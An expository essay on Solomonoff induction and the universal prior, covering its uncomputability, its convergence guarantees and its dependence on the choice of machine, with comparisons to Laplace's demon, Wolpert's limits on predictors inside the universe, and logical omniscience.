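# The universal prior's uncomputability and whether any agent can achieve ideal Bayesian induction

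## Bayesian prediction with every computable hypothesis

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that assigns a probability to each way the data so far might continue. It averages over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to hypotheses with short programs. The starting weights form the universal prior, or M. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it precise in 1970 and 1971. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a prior over all computable hypotheses and revises it by Bayes' rule with unlimited computation. No program can compute M, so the agent is an ideal, and it matters how much of its performance a real reasoner could achieve.

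Solomonoff's prior combines two old maxims. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace them to Epicurus, who held that one should never discard a theory that fits the observations, and to William of Occam, who advised keeping only the simplest. The prior keeps all the theories and gives the simpler ones more weight. Solomonoff's theory deals only with sequences of symbols. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this restriction on the grounds that a model of past data affects later decisions only through what it implies about future data, and that other learning problems can easily be recast as sequence prediction. For instance, a list of labelled pictures is a sequence in which the label of the newest picture is the next symbol. Bits are enough, since strings of 0s and 1s can encode any other symbols.

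### Bayes' rule on a stream of bits

A hypothesis about a stream of bits is a function μ that assigns each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the stream begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit continuations sum to the probability of the string itself, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A function with these properties is called a probability measure. Under μ, the probability that the next bit after x is 1 is μ(x1)/μ(x).

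A Bayesian starts with several such hypotheses and gives each a positive prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. After seeing the string x, the Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave to x, then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the new weights. The forecast for the next bit is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by these new weights.

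Suppose three hypotheses about a stream of bits each have a prior weight of 1/3: it is all zeros, it alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, or it comes from a fair coin. Suppose also that the first four bits are all 0.

| Data so far | All zeros | Alternating | Fair coin | Forecast that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
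| 000 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 0000 | 16/17 | 0 | 1/17 | 33/34 |

The second 0 refutes the alternating hypothesis, which gave it probability 0. The coin hypothesis remains possible but loses weight, because it gave 0000 a probability of only 1/16, while the all-zeros hypothesis gave it 1. The whole calculation can be done with one function, ξ(x), which is the prior-weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to x. Here ξ(0000) = (1 + 0 + 1/16)/3 = 17/48. The predicted probability of another 0 is ξ(00000)/ξ(0000), which again comes to 33/34. A function like ξ is called a mixture, and choosing a prior over hypotheses means choosing a mixture.

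If the stream instead repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, only the coin remains after the third bit, and the forecast stays at 1/2 however clear the pattern becomes. No evidence can raise a hypothesis's weight from zero, so more hypotheses have to be included at the start. They can't include every measure, because the measures on bit streams are uncountable and positive weights with a finite sum can cover only a countable collection, one whose members could be put in a numbered list. Solomonoff chose the computable measures.

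### Programs, universal machines and the halting problem

The standard definition of computation comes from Alan Turing's 1936 paper. A Turing machine works on an unbounded tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square. A finite table of instructions specifies, for each symbol and internal state, what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. The machine either reaches a halting state, with its output on the tape, or runs forever. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, a book-length study of Solomonoff's theory, singles out the universal machine in Turing's paper as especially important. Because a table of instructions is a finite text, a universal machine can take the coded table of any other machine as input and do what that machine would do. Every general-purpose computer is a universal machine apart from its limited memory. There are infinitely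 many universal machines, just as there are infinitely many possible programming languages.

No program can determine in every case whether another program will halt. The proof uses a trick that recurs throughout the theory of prediction. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that some program H can always determine, given numbers m and n, whether program m halts on input n. Then we can build a program G that, on input n, uses H to check whether program n halts on input n. If it doesn't, G outputs 0. If it does, G runs program n on input n and outputs the result plus one. G always halts, and since it is a program, it has a number, say k. On input k, G must output its own output plus one, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

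Running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts, but no general method can show that a program never halts. The same argument shows that no program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, although listing all programs is easy.

A measure μ is computable if some program, given any string x and any required precision, halts and outputs a fraction within that precision of μ(x). The fair-coin measure is computable because it assigns 2^(−n) to every string of n bits. Lower semicomputability is a weaker condition. A function is lower semicomputable if some program, given any input, prints an endless, never-decreasing sequence of fractions that converges to the function's value. The output need not show how close each fraction is to that value.

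Program length also measures simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine. Solomonoff published a form of the idea first, and Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 arrived at it independently. In the version used here, programs mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings cannot be compressed much. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of length n has a program that short. The complexity K(μ) of a measure μ is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

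### Two definitions of the universal prior

The first definition uses a universal monotone machine, which reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output bit by bit on another, without erasing. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when fair coin flips determine the bits of its program.

To turn this into a formula, call a program p minimal for x if reading p makes the machine print something that begins with x, while no shorter opening part of p would have done. The coin produces p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Two different minimal programs for x can never begin the same series of flips, so their probabilities add:

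M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where p runs over the minimal programs whose output begins with x.

A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. If a program that prints zeros forever is 20 bits long, that program alone makes the probability of a million zeros at least 2^(−20), compared with 2^(−1,000,000) for a fair coin. The weights of many long programs can also add up. In Solomonoff's account, a string has a high prior if it has short descriptions, many descriptions, or both.

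M is lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate M(x) from below. The algorithm runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Whenever it finds a new minimal program p for x, it adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total. The total never decreases, and its limit is M(x). The remaining gap at any stage depends on which of the programs that have not yet printed x will eventually do so.

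Levin's definition is a mixture. It ranges over semimeasures, functions that satisfy only the inequality ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) and give the empty string at most 1. In the form that Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, presents, it reads:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), where ν runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

The two definitions agree up to a constant factor because of how the universal machine works. Its program begins with a code word that names another machine, and the remaining bits are that machine's program. Random coin flips therefore select a machine, with a probability fixed by the length of its code word, and then supply its input. Each monotone machine run on random input yields a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Levin proved that every such semimeasure arises in this way. The coin-flip prior is thus a weighted average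 of them all. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter later proved, as Sterkenburg reports, that the two definitions produce exactly the same class of priors as the universal machine varies in one and the weights vary in the other.

In 1964 Solomonoff considered a mixture over only the computable measures and remarked that it was not itself computable. The obstacle is that no program can list exactly the computable measures, as the program G showed. Levin's wider class avoids this obstacle, because a program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with some repetitions, and the mixture over the class belongs to the class. The advantage of the wider class is less obvious for forecasting alone. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that someone who has given up on computing the prior could use the mixture over computable measures, which predicts computable data just as reliably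 and is a genuine probability measure.

M is not a probability measure, because M(x0) + M(x1) is strictly less than M(x). Some programs print x and then halt, or loop forever without printing another bit, so they count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). We can interpret the difference as the probability that the data end at x. Excluding these programs would require solving the halting problem.

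Solomonoff's repair is to rescale at every step. Suppose M(x) = 0.010, M(x0) = 0.006 and M(x1) = 0.003. The raw forecasts are 0.6 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 1, with 0.1 unaccounted for. Normalisation divides by the sum of the two continuations instead of by M(x), which gives 2/3 and 1/3. In symbols, the normalised prior M′ gives the empty string 1, and

M′(x1) = M′(x) · M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

with the matching formula for 0. Philosophers have a reason to care about the repair, as Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains: an agent whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The rescaled values are never smaller than the original ones, so the guarantees of the following pages survive. The cost is that M′ is no longer lower semicomputable. As the estimate of M(x0) rises, the estimate of M′(x1) can fall.

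### What the prior guarantees

Everything good about M as a predictor comes from one property, dominance. A prior dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability. For a mixture the proof is one line, since a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This holds for every string x and every μ in the class, which includes every computable measure. It also holds for M with a further constant factor.

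When a stream follows a computable rule with no randomness, dominance is almost enough to show that M's forecasts become accurate. The measure that predicts the stream with certainty gives probability 1 to each of its opening segments, so M never falls below some fixed positive number along the stream. M also never increases as a string grows, so its values along the stream approach a positive limit. The ratio of each value to the one before it, which is the probability M gives to the bit that actually comes next, therefore tends to 1.

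Dominance also limits surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability an agent gave to what it then observed. By taking logarithms of the inequality, we find that the total surprisal under M exceeds the total under μ by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant. In the example of the three hypotheses, the mixture had a surprisal of about 1.50 bits on 0000 and the all-zeros hypothesis had none, so the difference is within the limit of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The bound holds on every string, whatever produced it. Sterkenburg therefore reads it as a form of optimality, since M does nearly as well as any computable predictor, though M is not itself computable.

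When chance does play a part, no predictor can bring surprisal down to zero, and the natural target is the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M reaches it. Let a computable measure μ generate the stream. At each step take the difference between M's probability of a 0 and the true one, square it, and average over the streams that μ might produce. The sum of these averages over all steps, without end, satisfies

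total expected squared error ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant,

where ½ ln 2 is about 0.35. The constant does not depend on μ.

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant, for every x. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy of the true forecast against M's forecast, which for bits is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts, by Pinsker's inequality. The inequality still holds when M's probabilities sum to less than one, because the missing probability can only increase the relative entropy. Summing over the bits and dividing by two gives the bound.

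Suppose the true measure has a program of 100 bits. The total expected squared error is then at most about 35, plus the constant. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors over the infinite run is at most about 3,500, again apart from the constant. The theorem does not specify when they will occur. Hutter stresses that the errors need not shrink steadily, and a large one can follow a long stretch of excellent forecasts.

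Because the total is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability one, but exceptions are possible. A fair coin might come up 0 forever. M's forecast for 0 would then climb towards 1 while the true chance stayed at 1/2, so M would never converge to the truth. This stream has probability zero, and the theorem guarantees convergence only on a set of streams with total probability one. Hutter asked whether M converges at least on every stream that is Martin-Löf random for μ, meaning that M(x) never exceeds μ(x) by more than some fixed factor along the stream. The endless zeros fail this test for the fair coin. He showed that the question can't be settled using dominance alone.

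The difference between M's forecast and the true probability tends to zero for both possible bits, but their ratio tends to 1 only for the bit that occurs. Hutter illustrates this with a mixture of two hypotheses. Along a run of zeros, the true chance of a 1 at step t is ½t⁻³, while under the rival hypothesis it is ½t⁻². Both chances and the mixture's error tend to zero, but the mixture overstates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows in proportion to t. This kind of convergence is therefore little help to someone estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

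The theorem also assumes that the true measure is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out every mechanical calculation, and infer that the computable measures include essentially every conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg objects that the thesis concerns what a person or a machine can calculate, and that nature isn't known to be limited to what someone could calculate. The objection seems right, but M can still predict well under some uncomputable measures. If a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, no computable measure matches it, but the uniform mixture over all possible biases is computable, and it gives every string of n flips at least 1/(n + 1) of the probability that the true bias gives it. M's total surprisal is therefore at most log₂(n + 1) bits above the true bias's total, plus a constant. For a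 million flips, the logarithm is about 20 bits.

### The choice of universal machine

M and K both depend on the choice of universal machine. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. For any universal machines U and V, some program of c bits makes U imitate V. Putting it in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so complexity on U is at most c bits more than complexity on V, with the same c for every object. Similarly, M on U is at least 2^(−c) times M on V. The same argument works with U and V exchanged, so any two universal priors dominate each other.

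For two familiar programming languages, c is the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. The theorem applies once the two machines are fixed, whatever the object. Sterkenburg observes that if the object is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the gap between two machines can be "literally anything".

An ordinary universal machine U can easily be modified into a universal machine V whose prior favors a peculiar hypothesis. If the first bit of a program is 1, V prints a thousand zeros and then ones forever. If the first bit is 0, V runs U on the remaining bits. V is universal because it can run every program for U with just one extra bit. After a thousand zeros have been observed, the peculiar hypothesis still has weight 1/2 in V's prior, and the programs that start with 0 together have weight 1/2 times the probability that U's prior gave to a thousand zeros. If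 that probability was 1/100, V's prior gives a probability of at least 100/101 that the next bit is 1.

This is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" stated in terms of machines. Goodman defined an emerald as grue if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for the next one. Neth argues that whether green is simpler than grue depends on which operations the language treats as basic. On a "natural" machine, endless zeros have a shorter program than zeros that turn into ones, and on a "gruesome" machine the reverse is true. Both hypotheses give the observed zeros probability 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged from the prior until the first bit on which they differ.

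V recovers once that bit arrives, because another zero eliminates the peculiar hypothesis and V's prior then makes the same forecasts as U's. Priors based on other machines can keep predicting against the zeros for longer, but dominance limits how often they can do so. Suppose the loop printing zeros takes 20 bits on a natural machine, and a gruesome machine needs 1,000 bits to imitate the natural one. The gruesome prior's total surprisal on the endless zeros is then at most 1,020 bits. It incurs at least one bit each time it gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,020 times. The limit is finite for any given machine, but no single limit holds for all of them.

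Defenders of the theory rely on this kind of recovery. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that if two priors dominate each other, their forecasts, once normalised, converge to each other with probability one as the data accumulate. Different universal priors can still fail to agree in the limit on particular sequences, as Sterkenburg proved in work that, according to Neth, draws on a result of Hutter and Andrej Muchnik. Finite data pose a more serious problem. Neth grants that agreement in the long run gives the priors a kind of objectivity, but it gives no reason, after any finite number of green emeralds, to expect another green one. The theorem also does not settle the earlier choice of how to encode emeralds or stock prices as bits.

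Sterkenburg argues that because varying the machine produces the same priors as varying the weights in a mixture, choosing a universal machine is just choosing a Bayesian prior, with the usual freedom. He also doubts that the theory vindicates Occam's razor. The convergence proof uses dominance, which any positive weights on the computable measures provide; the weight on the true measure affects only the size of the bound. Even the link between short programs and high probability depends on feeding the machine fair coin flips. Other computable sources of random bits, such as a suitably biased coin, generate the same class of universal priors, but they don't give all programs of equal length the same weight.

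## Laplace's demon and the ideal Bayesian agent

In 1814 the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a predecessor of Solomonoff's agent, an intelligence that could calculate the entire future of the universe. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Like the ideal Bayesian agent, the demon can carry out any calculation its task requires, but it starts with far more knowledge.

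### Laplace's passage

The passage comes early in Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which Frederick Truscott and Frederick Emory translated into English in 1902. Laplace starts from the principle that nothing happens without a cause, not even an act of will. He argues that the present state of the universe is therefore the effect of the state before it and the cause of the one after. He then imagines an intelligence that, for one instant, knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe (a modern physicist would add the velocities). If it were also "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis", it could describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future and the past equally well.

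The idea predates Laplace. In *Laplace's Demon*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes Cicero, who wrote in 44 BC that anyone who could observe how all causes connect would know everything that was going to happen. Wagenmakers considers Laplace's unusual addition to be the claim that the demon can also reconstruct the past from the present. He also reports that philosophers such as John Earman distinguish determinism from predictability. Each state of the universe might fix the next even if predicting it is impossible in principle.

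Laplace put the demon near the start of a book on probability to explain why people need probability. He writes that even astronomy gives only "a feeble idea of this intelligence". His example from astronomy is the comet that terrified Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley identified it with the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and expected it to pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counts the prediction as a success, though the comet passed in mid-March.

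Laplace continues that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference is our ignorance. Probability therefore depends partly on what we know and partly on what we don't. He describes three urns, A, B and C, one of which contains only black balls while the other two contain only white ones. Someone who knows only this should assign a probability of 1/3 to drawing a black ball from C. They should raise it to 1/2 after learning that A contains white balls, and to 1 after learning that B does too, although the contents of C haven't changed. The demon knows what is in every urn, so it assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1.

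The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2026), in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, argues that readers have missed this point, possibly because of how Stephen Hawking presented the demon in *A Brief History of Time*. On his reading the demon is a "straw man", and Laplace's real point, which Lawrence calls Laplace's gremlin, is that we need probability to deal with our ignorance. The demon needs laws, data and computation. People lack complete laws and data, and they can't always shorten the computation. Some processes are what Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome without in effect working through every step.

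Lawrence's emphasis fits the passage's place in the book, but calling the demon a "straw man" goes too far. Laplace believed that the universe was deterministic. He also thought that the search for truth brings the human mind closer to the demon, although the mind will "always remain infinitely removed" from it. The demon is therefore an ideal, and Laplace never argues against it.

The ideal Bayesian agent follows a rule that Laplace gave for people, who lack his demon's complete knowledge. To find the probability of an expected event given a past one, Laplace divides the probability that both occur by the probability of the past event. With M as the prior, the probability that a 1 follows the string x is therefore M(x1)/M(x). Laplace then says that if a coin has come up heads more often than tails, we suspect a hidden cause that favors heads. Like us, the ideal Bayesian agent doesn't know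 the hidden cause, but it doesn't have our limits on memory and calculation.

### What the demon knows and what the agent learns

The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang nevertheless named a chapter of his French book on Bayesian reasoning "Le démon de Solomonoff". In a summary of the English edition, *The Equation of Knowledge*, he says the chapter introduces Solomonoff induction, which he calls "pure Bayesianism". The name "Solomonoff's demon" is apt in some respects and misleading in others.

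| | Laplace's demon | Ideal Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Present state of the world | Knows all of it | Knows only the bits received so far |
| Laws | Knows the true law | Starts with every computable law and must learn which holds |
| Computing power | Enough to apply the true law to the present state | Enough to evaluate M |
| Place | Laplace does not specify it | Outside the stream, which its forecasts do not affect |
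| Certainty | Every past and future event | The bits already received, but never the next one |

The agent has to learn what the demon already knows, but its total surprisal while learning can be limited. Suppose that the world follows a deterministic, computable law and that its starting state has a finite description. Then some program contains the law, the starting state and instructions for picking out the agent's observations, and it prints the whole stream of those observations. This program encodes the relevant part of the demon's knowledge, and its weight in M limits the agent's total surprisal, over an endless future, to the program's length in bits. If the program is 10,000 bits long, the agent's total surprisal is at most 10,000 bits, while the demon's is zero.

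The agent still never reaches the demon's certainty. After any finite amount of data, it gives some weight to programs that have printed the same bits so far but will print a different one next. For a perfectly regular stream, the probability it assigns to the correct next bit therefore approaches 1 without reaching it. The agent also need not discover what produces its data. If two laws imply the same observations with the same probabilities, no observation can favor one over the other, and the agent could predict extremely well without ever determining where a particular molecule is.

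### A finite calculation and an impossible one

The analogy fails most clearly over computing power. Consider a world of a million cells, each on or off, with a known rule for how each cell changes every second in response to its neighbours. Computing the world's state a billion seconds ahead takes 10^15 single-cell updates. A computer that performs a billion updates a second would finish in under twelve days. A larger world or a more distant date would make the calculation longer, perhaps too long for any machine that engineers could build, but it would still end. The same is true of any known computable law applied to a finitely specified state.

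Evaluating M takes more than a longer calculation of this kind, because a program can approach M(x) from below but can't in general find out how close it is. A faster machine would not change that. The agent therefore needs an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program halts. Hoang writes that pure Bayesianism demands "unreasonable computational capabilities", but that description fits the demon better.

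This contrast holds only if we ask the demon about a particular date. Suppose the world of cells had unlimited space and a rule that let someone build a universal machine inside it. The demon could calculate each state up to noon tomorrow and see whether the machine had halted by then. But no program can determine, for every input, whether the machine will ever halt. So if the demon sees the whole of an endless future, it needs an oracle too.

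### Chaos and chance

Laplace's physics describes positions with real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. A forecaster who knows only some of the digits faces chaos, the rapid growth of small errors. Suppose a world's state is a single number between 0 and 1, and its law doubles the number every second and drops anything before the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, the state over the next seven seconds is 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. A forecaster who took the starting number to be 0.301 would predict 0.528 instead of the final 0.4, because the error of 0.001 grows 128-fold. Forecasting one second further with the same accuracy requires one more binary digit of the starting number.

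The demon knows every digit of the starting number, so chaos does not affect its predictions. Suppose that each second the agent receives a 0 if the state is below 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. These bits are the binary digits of the starting number, in order. If that number was chosen uniformly at random, the digits behave like flips of a fair coin, and with probability one the agent's forecasts settle at 1/2. The agent then does no better than guessing, although the demon would predict every bit correctly. The limit on total surprisal no longer applies, because no finite program can output all the digits of a typical starting number.

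Quantum mechanics raises a more basic objection to the demon. Wagenmakers notes that on the Copenhagen interpretation, chance is an inherent property of nature's smallest elements. Even complete knowledge of the laws and the present state would then give only probabilities for many future events. The objection isn't conclusive, because other interpretations, such as David Bohm's, are deterministic. The ideal Bayesian agent can accommodate either view, since it can learn the probabilities of chance events as long as the true measure is computable.

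### Predictors inside the world they predict

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the physicist David Wolpert gives an argument against the demon that does not depend on particular laws of physics and assumes only that the predictor is part of the universe.

Wolpert starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe across all time. Each history is consistent with the laws of physics and includes the predictor considering a question and giving an answer. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. For each history u, the setup function X gives the question the device considers and the state of any apparatus it uses. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, which is yes in some histories and no in others. Each history therefore fixes the question, the device's answer and the correct answer.

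Let Γ be any feature of the universe with at least two possible values, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon. The device weakly infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to whether Γ equals γ. That is, in every history u where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) must be yes if Γ(u) = γ and no otherwise. An example adapted from Wolpert needs only three possible histories.

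| History | Question in the morning | Answer at 11 a.m. | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy |
| b | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |
| c | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |

The device is right in every history, so it weakly infers the state of the sky. It always answers no when asked whether the sky is clear, and this counts as a correct prediction because no possible history combines that question with a clear sky. Wolpert uses a lenient definition, which a device can meet even if it is right by accident. A device that can't meet this definition can't meet a stricter one either.

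No device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Will your answer be no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem uses a similar argument.

The question does not have to mention the device. Suppose that the state of the universe at any time fixes both its past and its future, and that Laplace himself is the predictor. He hears a question in the morning and settles on an answer at a set time before noon. The possible states of the universe in which he is thinking "yes" at that time will turn into a certain set of states by noon. In the morning, he is asked whether the universe will be outside this set at noon. If he answers yes, it will be inside the set, and if he answers no, it will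 be outside. Either way he is wrong about the state of the universe at a particular time, which the demon is supposed to know.

Wolpert concludes that even a universe that worked like a giant clock could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted the universe's future. The argument holds even if the universe is finite and has no chaos or quantum effects, and even if the predicting device can compute things no Turing machine can. It also holds if the device is given the correct value beforehand, because its final answer can still be wrong. Adding more demons to handle the questions the original fails on, with an overseer to choose among them, would not help, because the whole team would count as a single device that could not infer its own answer.

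Wolpert also proves that two distinguishable devices can't weakly infer each other. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other, so that what we ask one never limits what we can ask the other. If two such devices, Alice and Bob, could weakly infer each other, some setup of Bob would guarantee that he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer yes?", and some setup of Alice would guarantee that she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer no?" Because the two are distinguishable, some possible history includes both setups. Both must be right in that history, but Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ. So in any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others.

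A device that can't infer its own answers might still predict every eclipse and storm without error. Another device might infer those answers, so the argument doesn't show that any event is unpredictable for every device. The theorems concern guaranteed correctness, and a device without a guarantee may still be right almost all the time. They are also compatible with determinism, because the device's answer may follow inevitably from the earlier state of the universe even though no setup guarantees that the device will predict it correctly.

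Wolpert acknowledges that whether he has refuted Laplace depends on how we interpret Laplace, who never specifies that the intelligence is part of the universe. The theorems do not apply to an intelligence whose answers are not events in any history, or to Solomonoff's agent as long as it stays outside the stream. An oracle would let that agent evaluate M, but it would not help an agent inside the world correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?"

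## Logical omniscience and what can surprise the ideal agent

An agent that can evaluate M knows what each program would print, even if it doesn't know which program produces its data. Philosophers call such an agent logically omniscient, meaning it is certain of every logical truth and every consequence of what it believes. It can learn nothing from a proof or a calculation. Only data can surprise it, and M limits how large that surprise can be.

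### Certainty about logic and arithmetic

Logical omniscience follows from the axioms of probability, so it applies to every coherent Bayesian, whatever the prior. Under the axioms, no probability is negative, a statement that is true in every possible case has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose that A entails B. Then B can be true in two incompatible ways, with A or without it, so

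P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

If A entails B, an agent that is certain of A must also be certain of B, however long the shortest proof of B from A is. A logical truth T has probability 1 from the start. For any hypothesis H, the probability of H given T is P(H and T)/P(T), which equals P(H), so learning T doesn't change the probability of H.

Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses π as an example of a computable number, because known algorithms produce it to any precision. Its quadrillionth binary digit therefore follows from the definition of π, and the probability axioms require the statement that this digit is 0 to have a probability of 0 or 1. A person who hasn't seen the calculation would probably say 1/2 and then get one bit of surprisal from the result, while the ideal agent would get none.

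The agent can still learn from data that a stream consists of the binary digits of π. Once it is nearly certain of this, it is also nearly certain of every later digit, including the quadrillionth. A person who was equally certain about the stream would still have to calculate those digits.

Knowing a logical truth is also different from predicting a report of it. Suppose that the nth bit of a stream is 1 if program n halts and 0 otherwise. The agent could use the oracle that lets it evaluate M to find out which programs halt, but no computable hypothesis prints this stream, so the agent's total surprisal grows without limit, though very slowly. Anyone who knows how many of the first 2^20 programs halt can run them all until that many have halted, and then knows that the rest never will. That number takes about 20 bits to write down, so the agent's total surprisal on the first 2^20 bits,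 about a million, is only about 20 bits, plus a constant.

Philosophers disagree about whether people should be judged by the standard of logical omniscience. Lopez-Wild describes an exchange between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends ideal standards because anyone who uses a weaker one has to excuse some human limitations, such as a poor memory, while condemning others, such as delusional reasoning, and she thinks only convention separates the two. Thorstad replies that the excusable limitations are the fixed features of a reasoner's cognitive architecture, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. Lopez-Wild adds that the ideal standard doesn't distinguish a careful planner from someone who relies on horoscopes, since both fall short of it. This is a good reason not to judge people by that standard, but it is a weaker objection to studying the ideal agent to find out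 which parts of inquiry depend on data and which on calculation.

### Three measures of surprise

Suppose a person assumes that a coin is fair and then sees it produce 100 zeros in a row. Suppose also that the shortest program that prints 100 zeros is 20 bits long.

If 100 flips of a fair coin all come up zero, the surprisal of that sequence is −log₂ 2^(−100), or 100 bits. Every other sequence of 100 flips has the same surprisal, so this measure doesn't explain why the zeros look suspicious.

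Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti proposed a measure called Bayesian surprise, which is the distance that the data move a person's beliefs. For hypotheses h and data x, it is the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h given x) · log₂ (P(h given x) / P(h)), where h runs over the hypotheses.

If the person considers only the fair coin, the Bayesian surprise is zero whatever happens, because no outcome can change their beliefs. If they also start with a weight of 2^(−20), about one in a million, on the hypothesis that the coin always produces 0, the two hypotheses are about equally likely after 20 zeros. After 100 zeros, the always-zero hypothesis is about 2^80 times as likely as the fair coin, and the Bayesian surprise is about 20 bits.

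Randomness deficiency is surprisal minus Kolmogorov complexity:

d(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x).

For the zeros under the fair-coin model, the difference is 100 − 20 = 80 bits. For a typical sequence of 100 flips, it is about zero or slightly negative, because no program much shorter than 100 bits prints the sequence.

| Approximate values in bits | Fair coin only, 100 zeros | Fair coin only, typical sequence | Both hypotheses, 100 zeros | Both hypotheses, typical sequence |
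|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Randomness deficiency | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For someone who has considered only a fair coin, only randomness deficiency, of the three measures, separates the zeros from a typical sequence. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) uses a similar example, in which a coin that always gives heads is a much better explanation than a fair coin.

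A large deficiency is evidence against a model because it is improbable under that model. If d(x) is greater than c, then P(x) is less than 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(x)). The terms 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1, because no halting program is the beginning of another. The total probability of all n-bit strings with a deficiency above c is therefore less than 2^(−c), a bound that *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) also derives. A deficiency of 80 bits or more has a probability of less than about one in 10^24. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), the probability that the deficiency ever exceeds c is still at most 2^(−c), so a person can check after every flip. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) shows that, over an endless stream from a computable measure, a suitable version of the deficiency stays finite exactly when the stream is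 Martin-Löf random for that measure.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) make the psychological case for this measure in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*. They object that Bayesian surprise requires a list of hypotheses, whereas a brick coming through the window is surprising because nobody had considered the possibility. They quote Baldi and Itti's own admission about how a learner realises that its whole class of models is unsatisfactory, a process that "has so far eluded precise formalizations". An earlier paper, *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2014), sets a threshold for the deficiency, above which an observer should consider changing the model.

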